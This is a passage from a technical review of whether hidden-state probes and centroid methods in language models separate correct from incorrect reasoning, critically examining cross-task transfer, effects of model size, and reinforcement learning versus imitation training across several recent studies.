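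Difficulty is useful for other decisions, such as how many answers to sample. Zhou and colleagues set that number for each question using certainty over the first 1,000 tokens, and stopped early when certainty was high. This cut the number of generated tokens by 82.4% compared with always sampling 256 answers, while the accuracy of majority voting fell from 78.7% to 78.4%. Weighting the votes by certainty over the last 500 tokens, which relies on differences between answers to the same question, raised accuracy by 1.1 points.

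A small gain from selection doesn't prove that the within-question signal is weak, though. LTO had little to gain from selection on SVAMP because few questions had both correct and incorrect samples. Its success on those few questions suggests a within-question signal, even though its high AUROC and small gain alone could have come from a classifier that detected little besides difficulty.

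## Whether the separation carries over from one task to another

The strong version of the separability assumption is hardest to meet when it has to hold across tasks as well as questions. Tests across tasks have had mixed results, partly because they use two different kinds of label.

Some researchers give the model a finished statement, such as "37 + 15 = 52", and label it true or false. Others let the model answer a question and label its answer correct or incorrect. A direction that works for given statements may not work for the model's own answers. Suppose a model has learned the wrong capital for some country. It will give that capital when asked, and its hidden state for a statement with that capital may look like the hidden state for a true statement. Models tend to generate answers that fit what they have learned, so a direction that reflects whether a statement fits what the model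 has learned could separate most given statements and still miss most of the model's own mistakes, which a latent reward has to detect.

### Seven datasets and seven probes

Azizian and colleagues tested transfer on models' own answers. They used Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Phi 4 Mini, with seven datasets: NQ and SimpleQA (general knowledge), TriviaQA and SQuAD (general topics, with a passage to read), BioASQ (biology), SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) and GSM8K (harder word problems). The procedure was the same for every model:

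1. The model answered the questions, and a judge model with access to the reference answers labelled each answer correct or incorrect.
2. They took the hidden state at the token that ends the answer, or at the token before it, from either the last layer or the layer three quarters of the way through the model.
3. For each dataset, they fitted a logistic-regression probe and chose the strength of its penalty by cross-validation.
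4. They tested every probe on every dataset, which gives a seven-by-seven matrix of AUROCs, averaged over five runs.

Probes lost substantial AUROC in most of the 42 transfers between different datasets. The exceptions were transfers among TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA. Probes transferred poorly to and from the biology and mathematics datasets. These results are for Qwen's last layer at the final token, but the other models, layers and positions gave similar results. Azizian and colleagues report that Anqi Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in reasoning traces, where probes transferred between similar datasets but failed when the type of reasoning changed.

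The matrix pools answers to different questions, so some of the failures to transfer may reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than the correctness of the answers. The signs of a hard biology question could easily differ from those of a hard arithmetic problem, even if wrong answers to both had something in common.

### What the angles between probes can show

To explain the failures, Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' weight vectors. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which they call near-orthogonal, but the similarity between the TriviaQA and NQ probes was above 0.7. Probes with more similar weights transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59.

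"Orthogonal" is a strong word for this. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, which in the earlier example lowered a transferred probe's AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.76. In 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of only 0.017, so a value of 0.3 would be far from what unrelated directions normally produce. (Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, which can make chance cosines larger than this.)

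They also conclude that the angles cause the failures, but a correlation of 0.59 accounts for only about 35% of the variation in how much performance drops. The evidence is also weaker than the count of 42 transfers suggests, because seven probes form only 21 pairs, and the two transfers within each pair share the same cosine.

A more basic problem is that two probes can have very different weights and do the same thing. Suppose two coordinates of the hidden state always have nearly the same value. A probe that uses only the first and a probe that uses only the second have weight vectors at right angles, yet they give every trace nearly the same score. A better comparison is the correlation between the probes' scores on the same traces,

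$$\rho = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{(w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A)(w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B)}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the hidden states. This equals the cosine if $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and otherwise the two can differ greatly.

The same problem affects their evidence from sparse probes. They replaced the squared penalty on the weights with $\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The coordinates with non-zero weights are the probe's support. The sparse probes did as well as the ordinary ones, and their supports overlapped by less than 15% for most pairs of datasets, compared with more than 30% for TriviaQA and NQ. But when several coordinates carry nearly the same information, this penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, and small quirks of the data can determine which one. It would be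 useful to compare these figures with the overlap between two sparse probes fitted to different halves of the *same* dataset. If that were also around 30%, an overlap of 15% would be much weaker evidence of independence.

The loss of AUROC is therefore stronger evidence than the geometry, because it measures directly whether a probe works on another task.

### Training on several tasks

As noted earlier, a probe that Azizian and colleagues trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than the seventh's own probe.

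They then made the test easier. They took the six separate probes, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_6$, and used labelled answers from the seventh dataset to find the best weighted sum,

$$\theta_\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \alpha_i \theta_i.$$

Because the weights could be negative, the combined probe could have worked even on a task whose direction was simply reversed. It still did worse than a probe fitted freely to the seventh dataset, so part of the seventh direction must lie outside the space that the other six span. This is better evidence than the cosines, but it doesn't mean that *all* of the direction lies outside. Six vectors span a tiny part of a 3,584-dimensional space, and a probe can do worse than the best possible one and still be well above chance.

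A more complex classifier, a mixture of 16 small non-linear networks with a gate that learned which network to use for each hidden state, didn't help either. On an unseen task, it did no better than a linear probe trained on the same data, and worse than a linear probe trained on that task, even when its settings were chosen using that task. This isn't surprising. A gate can learn to tell six known tasks apart and apply a different rule to each, which would handle tasks with opposed directions. But answers from a seventh task mostly form their own cluster, and none of the 16 networks has learned a rule for it.

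Finally, they asked whether a more cautious threshold could make a transferred probe safe to use, with the aim of accepting no more than 30% of incorrect answers on an unseen task. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from labelled examples so that this limit holds on average for new examples of the same kind. A multi-task version also allows for variation between tasks.

| Threshold | Incorrect answers accepted: mean | Incorrect answers accepted: 80th percentile | Correct answers accepted: mean |
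|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Multi-task conformal | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Only the multi-task version stayed reliably below 30%, and it rejected about three quarters of the correct answers, which makes it a poor filter. But the table also contains some evidence against full orthogonality. The probes accepted correct answers more often than incorrect ones, by 15 to 31 percentage points on average, whereas a score unrelated to correctness would accept both equally often on every task. Some of the separation therefore did carry over. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, these rates would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.63 to 0.72, though this conversion is rough because the rates are averages over tasks.

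### A hyperplane fitted to 41 datasets

An earlier study, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), reached a more optimistic conclusion. It looked for one hyperplane that separates correct from incorrect answers on many tasks. The study gave LLaMA-2-7B-chat questions with answers attached, so its results concern statements the model read rather than ones it wrote. The incorrect answers came from multiple-choice options, altered facts or GPT models instructed to write convincing falsehoods.

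They first trained probes on TruthfulQA alone, then on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task. They tested both sets of probes on the same eight datasets, which came from three other kinds of task: answering short questions from memory, summarisation, and sentence completion. All figures in the table are accuracies.

| Method | TruthfulQA to TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA to eight others | 41 datasets to the same eight |
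|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.3% | 54.4% | 69.2% |
| Difference of means | 77.1% | 50.7% | 70.5% |
| Asking the model | 63.0% | 63.3% | 64.8% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 79.5% | 56.5% | 77.7% |

A probe trained on TruthfulQA was near chance on other datasets and did worse than asking the model whether the answer was correct. Training on many datasets raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points. The number of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples from each, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The result also held for Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, where a difference-of-means probe reached 77.1% and 73.9% accuracy, respectively.

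Performance varied across datasets, though. The difference of means scored 82.6% on SciQ, a set of science questions, but only 58.5% on NQ. Logistic regression averaged 79.1% when its training data included the test datasets, about ten points higher than when it was trained on the broad mixture and tested on new tasks.

The comparison between the two probes is encouraging for centroid methods. The difference of means, which is the direction a nearest-centroid rule uses, was 7 points less accurate than logistic regression when both were trained on data from the test datasets, but slightly more accurate on new tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that it is less able to fit quirks of the training data.

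Liu and colleagues trained their probes on the outputs of selected attention heads, the components in each layer that gather information from earlier tokens, rather than on whole hidden states. They chose the heads that best separated the training data and joined their outputs. Probes on ordinary layer outputs were at least three points less accurate. A hyperplane in this combined space needn't correspond to a hyperplane in any one layer.

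### How both results can hold

A single hyperplane can separate correct from incorrect reasoning on several tasks even if the tasks' directions are orthogonal. As in the earlier two-dimensional example, a probe trained on those tasks together can add up their directions and work on all of them. But it would be at chance on a new task whose direction is orthogonal to the others, so full orthogonality can't explain 70% accuracy on new tasks.

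A small shared component would explain both findings. Suppose the direction for task $t$ is

$$u_t = a\,c + \sqrt{1 - a^2}\; e_t,$$

where $c$ is a unit vector common to all tasks and $e_t$ is a unit vector specific to task $t$, at right angles to $c$ and to every other task's $e$. The cosine between any two tasks' directions is then $a^2$. If a probe averages the directions of $k$ tasks, its cosine with the direction of a new task is

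$$\frac{a^2}{\sqrt{a^2 + (1 - a^2)/k}}.$$

As $k$ grows, the specific parts average out, the shared part remains, and the cosine rises from $a^2$ towards $a$. With $a^2 = 0.2$, for example, any two tasks' directions look nearly unrelated, at an angle of 78°. If the clouds are round and equally wide and a probe has 84% accuracy on its own task, these are the accuracies on a new one:

| Tasks in the training data | Cosine with the new task's direction | Accuracy on the new task |
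|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 58% |
| 6 | 0.35 | 63% |
| 41 | 0.43 | 66% |
| No limit | 0.45 | 67% |

This is compatible with the results from six training datasets, where transfer was poor but probably above chance. It is also close to what Liu and colleagues found. Their probes performed near chance when trained on one dataset and considerably better when trained on 41, but never as well as a probe trained on the target.

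This model is only an illustration, since real tasks are not all equally related. Besides the number of datasets, the studies also differ in the language models they used, the parts of the network they examined and, most importantly, their labels. Even if a single direction tracked the truth of given statements across tasks, there might not be one that tracked the correctness of a model's own answers.

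### Statements about cities and sums

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, varied the task, its difficulty, the layer and the prompt separately. They gave the model statements labeled as true or false. Some were about cities, and these were plain ("The city of Paris is in France"), negated, or joined in pairs by "and". Others required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. The arithmetic statements were equations with one, two or three operations, and the false ones were wrong by at most 10. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

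At layer 25 of 32, a probe trained on one-operation equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the plain, negated and joined statements about cities. Arithmetic and geography have little in common on the surface, so this is strong evidence of a shared direction for simple statements. In the seven-dataset study, by contrast, mathematics was isolated from the other datasets. Much of the difference may come from the labels, which mark whether a given equation is true in the first study and whether the model's own answer is correct in the second. When the model reads "37 + 15 = 53", it can compute the sum and detect the mismatch. If it generated 53 itself, its calculation had probably already gone wrong, so there may be no mismatch to detect.

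Transfer depended on the layer. A probe trained on plain city statements was almost perfect on new plain statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probe had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. From the middle layers on, it worked on both kinds of statement. A failed transfer at one layer is therefore weak evidence about the model as a whole. The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the failures that Azizian and colleagues found, because they used late layers.

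Adding instructions also changed the probe directions. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the simple city statements, probes trained with and without this instruction were almost orthogonal. When tested on statements with the instruction, probes trained on bare statements lost a lot of accuracy on counting, and at certain layers on simple city statements, but stayed fairly accurate on arithmetic. But instructions improved transfer between tasks when they were used in both training and testing. The one-operation probe then reached 1.00 on the city statements, and a probe trained on two-operation equations, which had transferred weakly before, reached 0.96. For a latent reward, centroids or probes fitted under one prompt may therefore stop working under another, even if the questions stay the same.

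Probes transferred poorly to harder tasks. A probe trained on counting over two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city lists, whereas one trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. A probe trained on two-operation equations scored below 0.65 on three-operation ones. In two-dimensional plots, true and false statements overlapped heavily for equations with two or more operations and for the longer lists. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions fail when the model has to keep track of intermediate results. They acknowledge that the harder statements were also longer, so length may have contributed.

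The models in this experiment had to judge each statement without writing anything down. A page of mathematical reasoning has many more intermediate results than a three-operation equation, which could be a problem for latent rewards, but those results are in the text, where later tokens can use them. The experiment doesn't show whether having them there makes truth easier to read from the hidden states.

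### Programs in other languages and from other benchmarks

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, studied transfer with programs that the models had written themselves. They sampled ten programs per problem from Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b and labeled each program correct or incorrect by running it against tests. Some experiments changed the programming language (Python, C++ or Java) but kept the problems similar. Others changed the benchmark, from LiveCodeBench's algorithmic puzzles to BigCodeBench's practical tasks or the reverse.

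Unlike the studies above, this one reports within-question AUROCs. The next table gives them for linear probes on states from the model's own generation. Each probe is tested on new problems, either in the language it was trained in ("same") or in a different one ("other").

| Hidden state | Comparison | Qwen3-Coder: same | Qwen3-Coder: other | gpt-oss: same | gpt-oss: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
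| End of the program | Pooled | 0.895 | 0.795 | 0.864 | 0.673 |
| End of the program | Within-question | 0.620 | 0.627 | 0.781 | 0.623 |
| End of the prompt | Pooled | 0.891 | 0.755 | 0.720 | 0.669 |
| End of the prompt | Within-question | 0.514 | 0.531 | 0.524 | 0.478 |

(The last row should be 0.5, because all programs for a problem share the same prompt. The deviations give an idea of the noise in the other figures.)

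For Qwen3-Coder, the probe reached a pooled AUROC of 0.795 in a new language, but a probe that had seen only the prompt did almost as well, so most of what transferred was the ability to recognise hard problems. The probe was weak at separating good from bad programs for the same problem in the original language, and this stayed the same in the new one. The gpt-oss result is the clearest measurement here of a real separation within problems that mostly failed to carry over. The probe separated good from bad programs for the same problem quite well, with an AUROC of 0.781, but most of that advantage over chance disappeared in another language.

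Changing the benchmark had a similar effect on another probe, which used the hidden state after the model had been asked whether the program was correct. For Qwen3-Coder, this probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.844 on LiveCodeBench when it was trained there, but 0.697 when it was trained on BigCodeBench. The probability that the model assigned to "Yes" had an AUROC of 0.815 without any training on hidden states.

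Campos and colleagues also tried to predict whether the model's yes-or-no verdict on a program was right. This differs from predicting whether the program is correct, since a model can be right to reject a bad program. Ordinary probes for this target fell to between 0.476 and 0.516 on the other benchmark. Restricting the probe to part of the hidden state helped when the language changed. They searched for a six-dimensional part that controls the verdict, meaning that copying its values from the model's run on one program to its run on another also transfers the verdict. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe on this part fell only from 0.758 to 0.728 in a new language, while a probe on the full state fell from 0.761 to 0.668.

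The refinement gave no such advantage for gpt-oss. At some of its layers, copying the six values produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, but a probe on those values predicted whether the verdict was correct with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58. Directions that determine a model's answer therefore don't necessarily predict whether the answer is correct.

### Transfer tests of latent rewards

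Du and colleagues used the classifiers they had trained for Huginn on one dataset to select answers on others. Even a classifier trained on the commonsense questions in CommonsenseQA improved accuracy on GSM8K, SVAMP and GSM-Symbolic, a set of variations on GSM8K problems. Classifiers trained on the target datasets themselves improved accuracy over a single answer by 5.9 points on GSM8K, 2.1 on SVAMP and 4.0 on GSM-Symbolic. These gains are a rough upper limit on what transfer could achieve.

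Selection compares only answers to the same question, so recognising easy questions can't produce these gains. The result is therefore some of the best evidence that a within-question signal can carry over between tasks. But the signal may be fairly generic. In the arithmetic example described earlier, Huginn's failed trajectory seemed to stop halfway through the problem, and a classifier could learn to detect unfinished computation from any dataset. The classifier used for selection is also non-linear and reads the whole trajectory, so its success doesn't imply that the same hyperplane separates correct from incorrect reasoning across tasks.

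Du and colleagues also trained one classifier on all the datasets together, and it did about as well as the specialised ones. This is useful in practice but a weaker test of transfer, because every target dataset was in the training data. A network with hundreds of millions of parameters could learn a separate rule for each dataset. Training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out, for each dataset in turn, would show whether varied training data helps with new tasks.

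Liang and colleagues tested whether CLUE transfers across tasks by applying centroids from mathematics problems to GPQA. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the answers selected from 64 rollouts per question.

| Model | Random pick (expected) | Vote among 64 | CLUE top@1 | CLUE top-maj@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | 41.9 | 44.4 | 46.5 | 44.4 |
| Polaris-4B | 55.2 | 56.6 | 52.5 | 59.6 |
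| DeepSeek-8B | 54.9 | 61.1 | 56.6 | 62.6 |

Over the three models, CLUE's first choice beat a random pick by 1.2 points on average, compared with about 22 points for Nemotron-1.5B on AIME 2024. For Polaris-4B, CLUE's first choice was right 52.5% of the time, less often than a random pick. Liang and colleagues instead highlight the same model's 59.6% and conclude that the separation is a fundamental property of reasoning rather than specific to mathematics.

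The votes among the 16 answers CLUE ranks highest look better, with gains of 0, 3.0 and 1.5 points over the full vote. The percentages are consistent with a test of 198 questions, so these are gains of zero, six and three questions. They are compatible with the poor first choices, because a weak ranking can improve a vote by removing some of the worst answers and still be too noisy to identify the best one. The poor first choices may also have a systematic cause. Liang and colleagues reranked answers by distance to the success centroid alone, and on a chemistry question the closest rollout may be the one that most resembles a mathematics solution, whether or not it is correct.

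The other test of CLUE used WebInstruct-verified, which covers physics, law, finance and the humanities. It used new centroids computed from 5,000 of the dataset's training questions, so it tests whether one pair of centroids can work across many subjects, rather than whether centroids computed from mathematics transfer to other subjects. CLUE correctly classified 60.4% of Nemotron-1.5B's answers and 59.2% of Polaris-4B's, compared with 54.0% and 48.1% for GPT-4o as judge.

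These accuracies depend on how many of the answers were correct. The results table lists 1,263 / 2,737 for Nemotron-1.5B and 1,584 / 2,024 for Polaris-4B, which are probably the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. The first pair adds up to 4,000, or four answers to each of the 1,000 test questions, and this reading gives the larger model the higher share of correct answers, as expected. If this reading is right, labelling every answer "incorrect" would be accurate 68.4% of the time for Nemotron-1.5B, 8 percentage points more than CLUE, and 56.1% of the time for Polaris-4B, 3 points less than CLUE.

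CLUE could still be useful on these subjects, because always guessing "incorrect" has a balanced accuracy of only 50%. With the same counts, CLUE's balanced accuracy for Nemotron-1.5B could be between 44% and 71%, depending on how its errors were divided between the two classes. For Polaris-4B it must be between 54% and 64%. So there is some signal for the larger model, but these results are much weaker than the "strong evidence" Liang and colleagues take them to be. As with most of the AIME classification results, the signal could come partly from recognising hard questions.

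### What a mixture of tasks does to each method

Clustering is the method most affected by mixing tasks. With two clusters, K-means would tend to separate, for example, mathematics from trivia rather than correct answers from incorrect ones. Using more clusters might split each task further, but someone would still need labels to find out which clusters contain the correct answers.

CLUE uses one centroid for correct reasoning and one for incorrect reasoning. When each centroid is computed over several tasks, the direction from the incorrect centroid to the correct one averages the tasks' separate directions. Components that the tasks share remain, unrelated components shrink, and opposed components cancel. If the tasks have different shares of correct answers, the direction also points partly from hard tasks to easy ones, as it does with questions of unequal difficulty.

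The threshold can also fail, because all the traces from one task may lie on the same side of the midpoint between the centroids. The rule then gives them all the same label, even if it ranks them well. CLUE subtracts the opening state, which may remove some of this offset, and reranking isn't affected by it. Poor classification across many subjects therefore doesn't rule out useful reranking.

Unlike an average, a trained linear probe can learn to ignore the directions along which tasks differ, but it still fails on opposed tasks. A non-linear classifier can handle opposed tasks if they resemble tasks in its training data.

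The mixture doesn't affect Latent-GRPO's centroids, because each comes from a single question. But whether correct rollouts cluster at all can vary between tasks. Correct solutions to an arithmetic problem end in the same number. Two correct programs or two good legal arguments may have little in common, so the rollout nearest the centre of such a group may not be the best.

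## How model size and training method change the separation

Larger models usually make fewer mistakes, and that alone improves most of the scores researchers use to measure separability. To show that size affects separability, researchers have to find a difference in the hidden states themselves. Comparisons of training methods have the same problem, because reinforcement learning also makes models more accurate.

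### Why size is hard to isolate

CLUE's results for choosing one of 64 answers illustrate the problem. On the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, its first choice was right 32 times for Nemotron-1.5B, 48 times for Polaris-4B and 52 times for DeepSeek-8B. Judged by accuracy, CLUE works best for the largest model. But a random pick from the larger models is already right most of the time, so it is fairer to ask how much of the possible improvement CLUE achieved:

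| Model | Random pick (expected) | CLUE's first choice | Solved at least once | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | 24.0 | 32 | 42 | 44% |
| Polaris-4B | 46.4 | 48 | 53 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-8B | 48.9 | 52 | 56 | 44% |

The last column shows no trend with size. (It is also noisy, since the figure for Polaris-4B comes from a gain of only 1.6 problems.)

Higher accuracy also helps methods without labels by making correct answers the majority more often. If a model's wrong answers to a question all agree with each other, and its chance of a correct answer rises from 60% to 80%, the share of groups of eight answers with a correct majority rises from 59% to 94%. Latent-GRPO would therefore work much better for the more accurate model, even if the hidden states of its correct and incorrect answers were no further apart.

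AUROC doesn't depend directly on the share of correct answers, but the kinds of errors a model makes can change with its size. A small model gets some easy questions wrong, while a large one fails mostly on hard questions. Pooled AUROC might rise because difficulty predicts correctness better, or fall because the remaining errors are subtler. Within-question AUROC avoids comparing answers across questions, but it needs questions that the model answers sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly, and a very accurate model has few of those. Giving the larger model harder questions fixes the shortage, but then the two models are answering different questions.

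Models of different sizes often also differ in training. Nemotron-1.5B and Polaris-4B were trained with reinforcement learning, whereas DeepSeek-8B was trained to imitate the written reasoning of a much larger model.

### A Brier score that depends on the base rate

*What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) reports that a probe was better calibrated on larger models, comparing Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 14 billion parameters. Partway through a solution, the model writes a question about its own reasoning for a "teacher", usually a copy of itself. Before the teacher replies, a small non-linear probe reads the last layer's state from before and after the question and predicts how often the model will reach the correct answer.

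Their measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Luo and colleagues give a score of 0.157 for the smallest model and 0.121 for the largest, where lower is better. They write that calibration improves linearly with size.

A Brier score can improve even if the probe learns nothing about individual answers. If a share $\pi$ of the answers is correct, a probe that always predicts $\pi$ scores $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 0.157 when 80.5% of answers are correct and 0.121 when 85.9% are. A rise in accuracy of about five points could therefore produce the whole improvement. In the same study, the models' majority-vote accuracy without extended thinking rose by more than that, from 84.9% to 96.0% on GSM8K and from 76.5% to 88.5% on MATH-500. The relevant base rate, though, is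 that of the traces the probe scored, which may be different. Dividing the Brier score by $\pi(1-\pi)$ would make the comparison fairer.

The appendix also contains a different set of scores, which do not improve steadily. In the next table, calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct answers.

| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | Correlation with correctness |
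|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.197 | 0.103 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.209 | 0.157 | 0.237 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.195 | 0.154 | 0.331 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.177 | 0.109 | 0.205 |

The Brier score barely differs among the Qwen3 models, and calibration error is higher for the two larger ones. Olmo-3-7B-Think has the best Brier score of the four models but the weakest correlation with correctness, which would be expected if the Brier score mainly reflected the base rate.

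The higher correlation for the 14-billion-parameter model is some evidence that its answers are easier to rank. But the correlation is calculated across different questions, and Luo and colleagues found that the probe's score also follows question difficulty. On validation data, the largest model's probe explained 55% of the variance, compared with 80% for both smaller models. It had only 556 training examples, while theirs had 988 and 1,533, so the gap can't be attributed to model size alone. The study therefore doesn't establish a trend with model size in either direction.

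### Comparisons within one family

Subhnil and colleagues' probe predicted correctness equally well in the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, with an AUROC of 0.81 for both.

Model size seemed to affect which errors the probe missed. For each model, the analysis compared derailed traces, in which success became very unlikely at some step, with near misses, in which it stayed possible. It controlled for trace length, answer position, problem difficulty and the highest success rate reached at any point in the trace. A derailed trace was more likely than a near miss to pass as correct, by 12.5 percentage points for the larger model (95% interval 10.4 to 14.3) and 3.7 points for the smaller one (1.2 to 6.4). Perhaps the errors that derail a larger model look more like sound reasoning, but one pair of models can't establish that.

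Furuya and Tanimura's StALT measure also shows no general trend across three sizes of Qwen3. Its AUROC rose with model size on GPQA Diamond, but the AUROC of a simple token count rose too, so most of the increase could come from length becoming more informative.

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project for a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, comes closest to holding training constant while varying model size. It used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Both models learned an arithmetic task from the same demonstrations and then had 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.980 for the smaller model and 0.974 for the larger one. Both values are close to 1, which left little room for the larger model to do better.

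Du and colleagues provide some of the better evidence that separation improves with model size. They tested LTO, which uses a trained classifier to choose among 20 answers, on two sizes of Llama-2. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | 7B: one answer | 7B: majority vote | 7B: LTO | 13B: one answer | 13B: majority vote | 13B: LTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 22.3 | 27.5 | 38.9 | 30.6 | 41.7 | 53.4 |
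| GSM-Symbolic | 20.4 | 30.2 | 31.6 | 27.3 | 37.9 | 44.2 |
| SVAMP | 47.3 | 59.8 | 77.6 | 52.1 | 61.2 | 79.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 39.9 | 49.3 | 60.6 | 39.8 | 50.1 | 65.0 |
| MBPP | 18.9 | 19.3 | 23.7 | 24.7 | 26.3 | 32.2 |

LTO's lead over majority voting was greater for the larger model on all five datasets, though only by 0.3 points on GSM8K and 0.1 on SVAMP. CommonsenseQA is the most informative dataset because the two models have almost the same accuracy on it, both with one answer and with a majority vote. LTO improved on a single answer there by 20.7 points for the smaller model and 25.2 for the larger one, and a difference in average accuracy can't explain the larger model's greater gain.

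The difference between the models could still have other causes. The larger model may have given both correct and incorrect answers to more questions, and selection can help only on those questions. Its classifier also had more hidden-state values to use, since Llama-2-13B has 40 layers with vectors of 5,120 numbers, compared with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers for the smaller model.

The results differed more between model families than between these sizes. On GSM8K, LTO beat majority voting by 3.6 points for Mistral-7B, 4.3 for OLMo-7B and 11.4 for Llama-2-7B. On CommonsenseQA, the leads were 2.1, 8.1 and 11.3 points. These three models are about the same size, so something else, such as their training data, must have affected how well the classifier worked.

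### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Liang and colleagues argue that training method largely determines whether correct and incorrect reasoning separate. Supervised fine-tuning makes each token of the example solutions more probable, whereas reinforcement learning uses solutions the model generates.

The comparison covered two models trained by imitation, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-4B, and two trained by reinforcement learning, Nemotron-1.5B and Polaris-4B. The test used AIME 2024, and one model's traces could be run through a second model and ranked by the second model's hidden states.

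When the imitation-trained models ranked their own answers, a vote among the top 16 was about as accurate as a vote among all 64, or less accurate. But when Nemotron-1.5B ranked DeepSeek-7B's answers, accuracy rose from 76.7% with the full vote to 80.0%. Accuracy on Qwen3-4B's answers was 83.3% when Polaris-4B ranked them and 80.0% when Qwen3-4B ranked them itself.

Liang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the feedback each group received. Imitation trains a model on correct solutions but never penalises incorrect ones, so it does little to make the model represent incorrectness distinctly. Reinforcement learning contrasts successes with failures, which would push the hidden states for the two apart.

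The evidence for this is limited. Each of the two improvements is a single AIME problem. The four models also differ in size and in what they learned before the final stage of training. Polaris-4B and Qwen3-4B are the closest match, because Polaris-4B is Qwen3-4B with further reinforcement learning. When these two models judged the same answers, the difference was again one problem.

DeepSeek-8B, which Liang and colleagues left out of this comparison, is a counterexample in their results. It was trained by imitation, so on their account CLUE should work poorly for it. But CLUE achieved 44% of the possible gain for DeepSeek-8B, the same share as for Nemotron-1.5B and more than for Polaris-4B.

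Reinforcement learning may well sharpen the separation between correct and incorrect reasoning, but it probably isn't necessary for it. Text contains mistakes, corrections and arguments about who is right, so a model that learns to recognise errors can better predict what comes next. Marks and Tegmark found directions that separate true statements from false ones in LLaMA-2-13B, which had been trained only to predict text. A model can therefore represent falsehood, at least in simple statements, without having been penalised for false statements.

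### One base model with three kinds of training

Comparing versions of one model removes differences in size and architecture. Sun and colleagues did this with three versions of Llama 3.1 8B:

- the base model, trained to predict text
- the Instruct version, which also had supervised instruction tuning and training on human preferences
- a version trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1

Sun and colleagues had a base model, its Instruct version and a version trained to imitate reasoning solve GSM8K problems in numbered steps, and took the hidden state just before each step began. In all three models, linear probes could predict from that state which step came next. Probes also transferred between models. At its best layer, a probe trained on the base model had an accuracy of at least 0.97 on the Instruct version for every step from the second to the fifth. Sun and colleagues conclude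 that this structure already exists in the base model and that later training mostly changes how early in the network it appears. For example, the accuracy of a first-layer probe at detecting that the final answer was about to begin was above 0.99 in the version trained to imitate reasoning, compared with 0.93 in the base model and 0.80 in the Instruct version.

(Accuracy flatters these probes somewhat. Each one separates a single position from all the others, so with six equally common positions, always answering "no" would be right 83% of the time. At the first layer, a probe may also be detecting formatting, since the hidden state there has had little processing.)

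This finding is compatible with the claim that training creates the geometry, because the structure that Sun and colleagues found in the base model reflects step number, not correctness. Two traces can both be at step four when only one of them is right. Sun and colleagues measured the AUROC for correctness only in the Instruct version.

Their transfer tests suggest that information about the step number transfers better than information about correctness. Probes for the step number, trained on GSM8K, kept an accuracy of at least 0.85 on MATH-500 and on MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions. The correctness probe's accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on MATH-500, 0.64 on MMLU, and 0.60 on GSM8K itself when the model chose its own format. The step structure that the three versions share is therefore not evidence that they share a direction for correctness. Reinforcement learning with a checker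 wasn't the distinguishing feature of any of the three, so the study can't directly test Liang and colleagues' explanation.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

Yeung and Ramaswamy compared the same model before and after such training. In their task, Countdown, the model gets three or four numbers and has to write an equation that uses each number once and equals a given target. A program checks the result exactly.

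They took a 0.5-billion-parameter model already trained on example solutions and trained it for 100 more steps with RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that uses the average reward of the other rollouts in a group as each rollout's baseline. They then fitted linear probes to hidden states at several positions, using 406 problems outside the model's training set, and tested each probe only on problems it had not seen.

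| Comparison | AUROC after imitation | AUROC after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| End of the reasoning, pooled | 0.904 | 0.980 |
| End of the reasoning, average within each problem | 0.882 | 0.927 |
| Confident phrases such as "this works", pooled | 0.887 | 0.852 |
| Random positions, pooled | 0.562 | 0.562 |

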